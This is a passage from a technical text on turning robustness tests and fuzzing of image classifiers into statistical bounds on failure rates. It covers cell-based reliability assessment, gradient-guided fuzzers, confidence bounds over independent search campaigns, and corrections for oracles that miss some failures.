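Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turn this weighting into an assessment method. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate how robustly the network gives the correct answer in each cell and how likely an input in use is to fall there. Combining these estimates gives the probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. Robustness tests like a fuzzer's thus become evidence about reliability,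 as long as the tester knows the true class in each cell. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) addresses the same problem for networks that form part of a larger system.

The number of cells makes this difficult. Splitting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into just "dark" and "bright" gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a 237-digit number. A tester can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so most of the result depends on how the method estimates the rest. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their prototype on simplified case studies.

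Where labelled images from real use exist, an ordinary test set measures the failure rate more directly. The traffic-sign network in the FuzzInsight experiment misclassified 38 of 12,631 test images, or 0.3%. If those images are representative, 0.3% is an estimate of the network's failure rate in use, which a count of misclassified images from fuzzing cannot provide. Fuzzing is more useful for conditions that are rare in the test set, such as fog, because a few thousand ordinary photographs may include hardly any taken in fog.

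### Attackers and gradient searches

An attacker can follow the gradient to a failure that random tests would rarely hit, as in the two-pixel network. If attackers can choose the input, even one failure within their reach puts the network at risk. No number of random tests can rule out such a failure, but a proof that covers the whole box can.

DLFuzz and DeepXplore use gradients too, so their tests are not independent samples. If DLFuzz tries 1,500 mutated images from 500 photographs and finds no failures, the tester cannot use n = 1,500 in the formula, because the three mutations of each photograph follow from the same gradient.

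The tester can still get a valid bound by treating the whole search from one seed as a single test. If a search with fixed settings and a fixed time limit fails to change the label of any of 500 randomly drawn photographs, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at most 0.6% of photographs from that source. The bound holds only if each search starts afresh. DLFuzz normally keeps its record of covered neurons from one image to the next, so the tester would have to reset it before each search.

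This approach also avoids adaptive bias, since the fuzzer can change its sampling freely within a search. But n is much smaller, because it counts campaigns instead of inputs. If ten independent campaigns find no failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an eleventh would find one is still 26%, however many millions of inputs each campaign tried. The bound also applies only to that search, so it would not cover hidden counterexamples like those of Zhou and colleagues.

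### Failures that the oracle does not flag

Every bound in this section applies only to failures that the oracle would flag. Böhme notes the same limit for ordinary programs, where the tools that detect memory errors miss some of them. He compares this to ecology, where experts who judged whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee were right only about 60% of the time.

A tester who knows what share of failures the oracle detects can correct the bound by dividing it by that share. Gorbett and colleagues measured a share of about 40% for pairs of language models. With an oracle that detects 40% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 500 tests with no detected failures would be 0.6%/0.4 = 1.5% instead of 0.6%.

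Invariance checks cannot detect when a network gives a photograph and its mutated copy the same wrong label, so even a billion clean checks put no limit on how often this happens. To get a limit, the tester can have people label a random sample of the images that passed. If the network labeled all 300 images in such a sample correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that it mislabeled at most about 1% of the images that passed.
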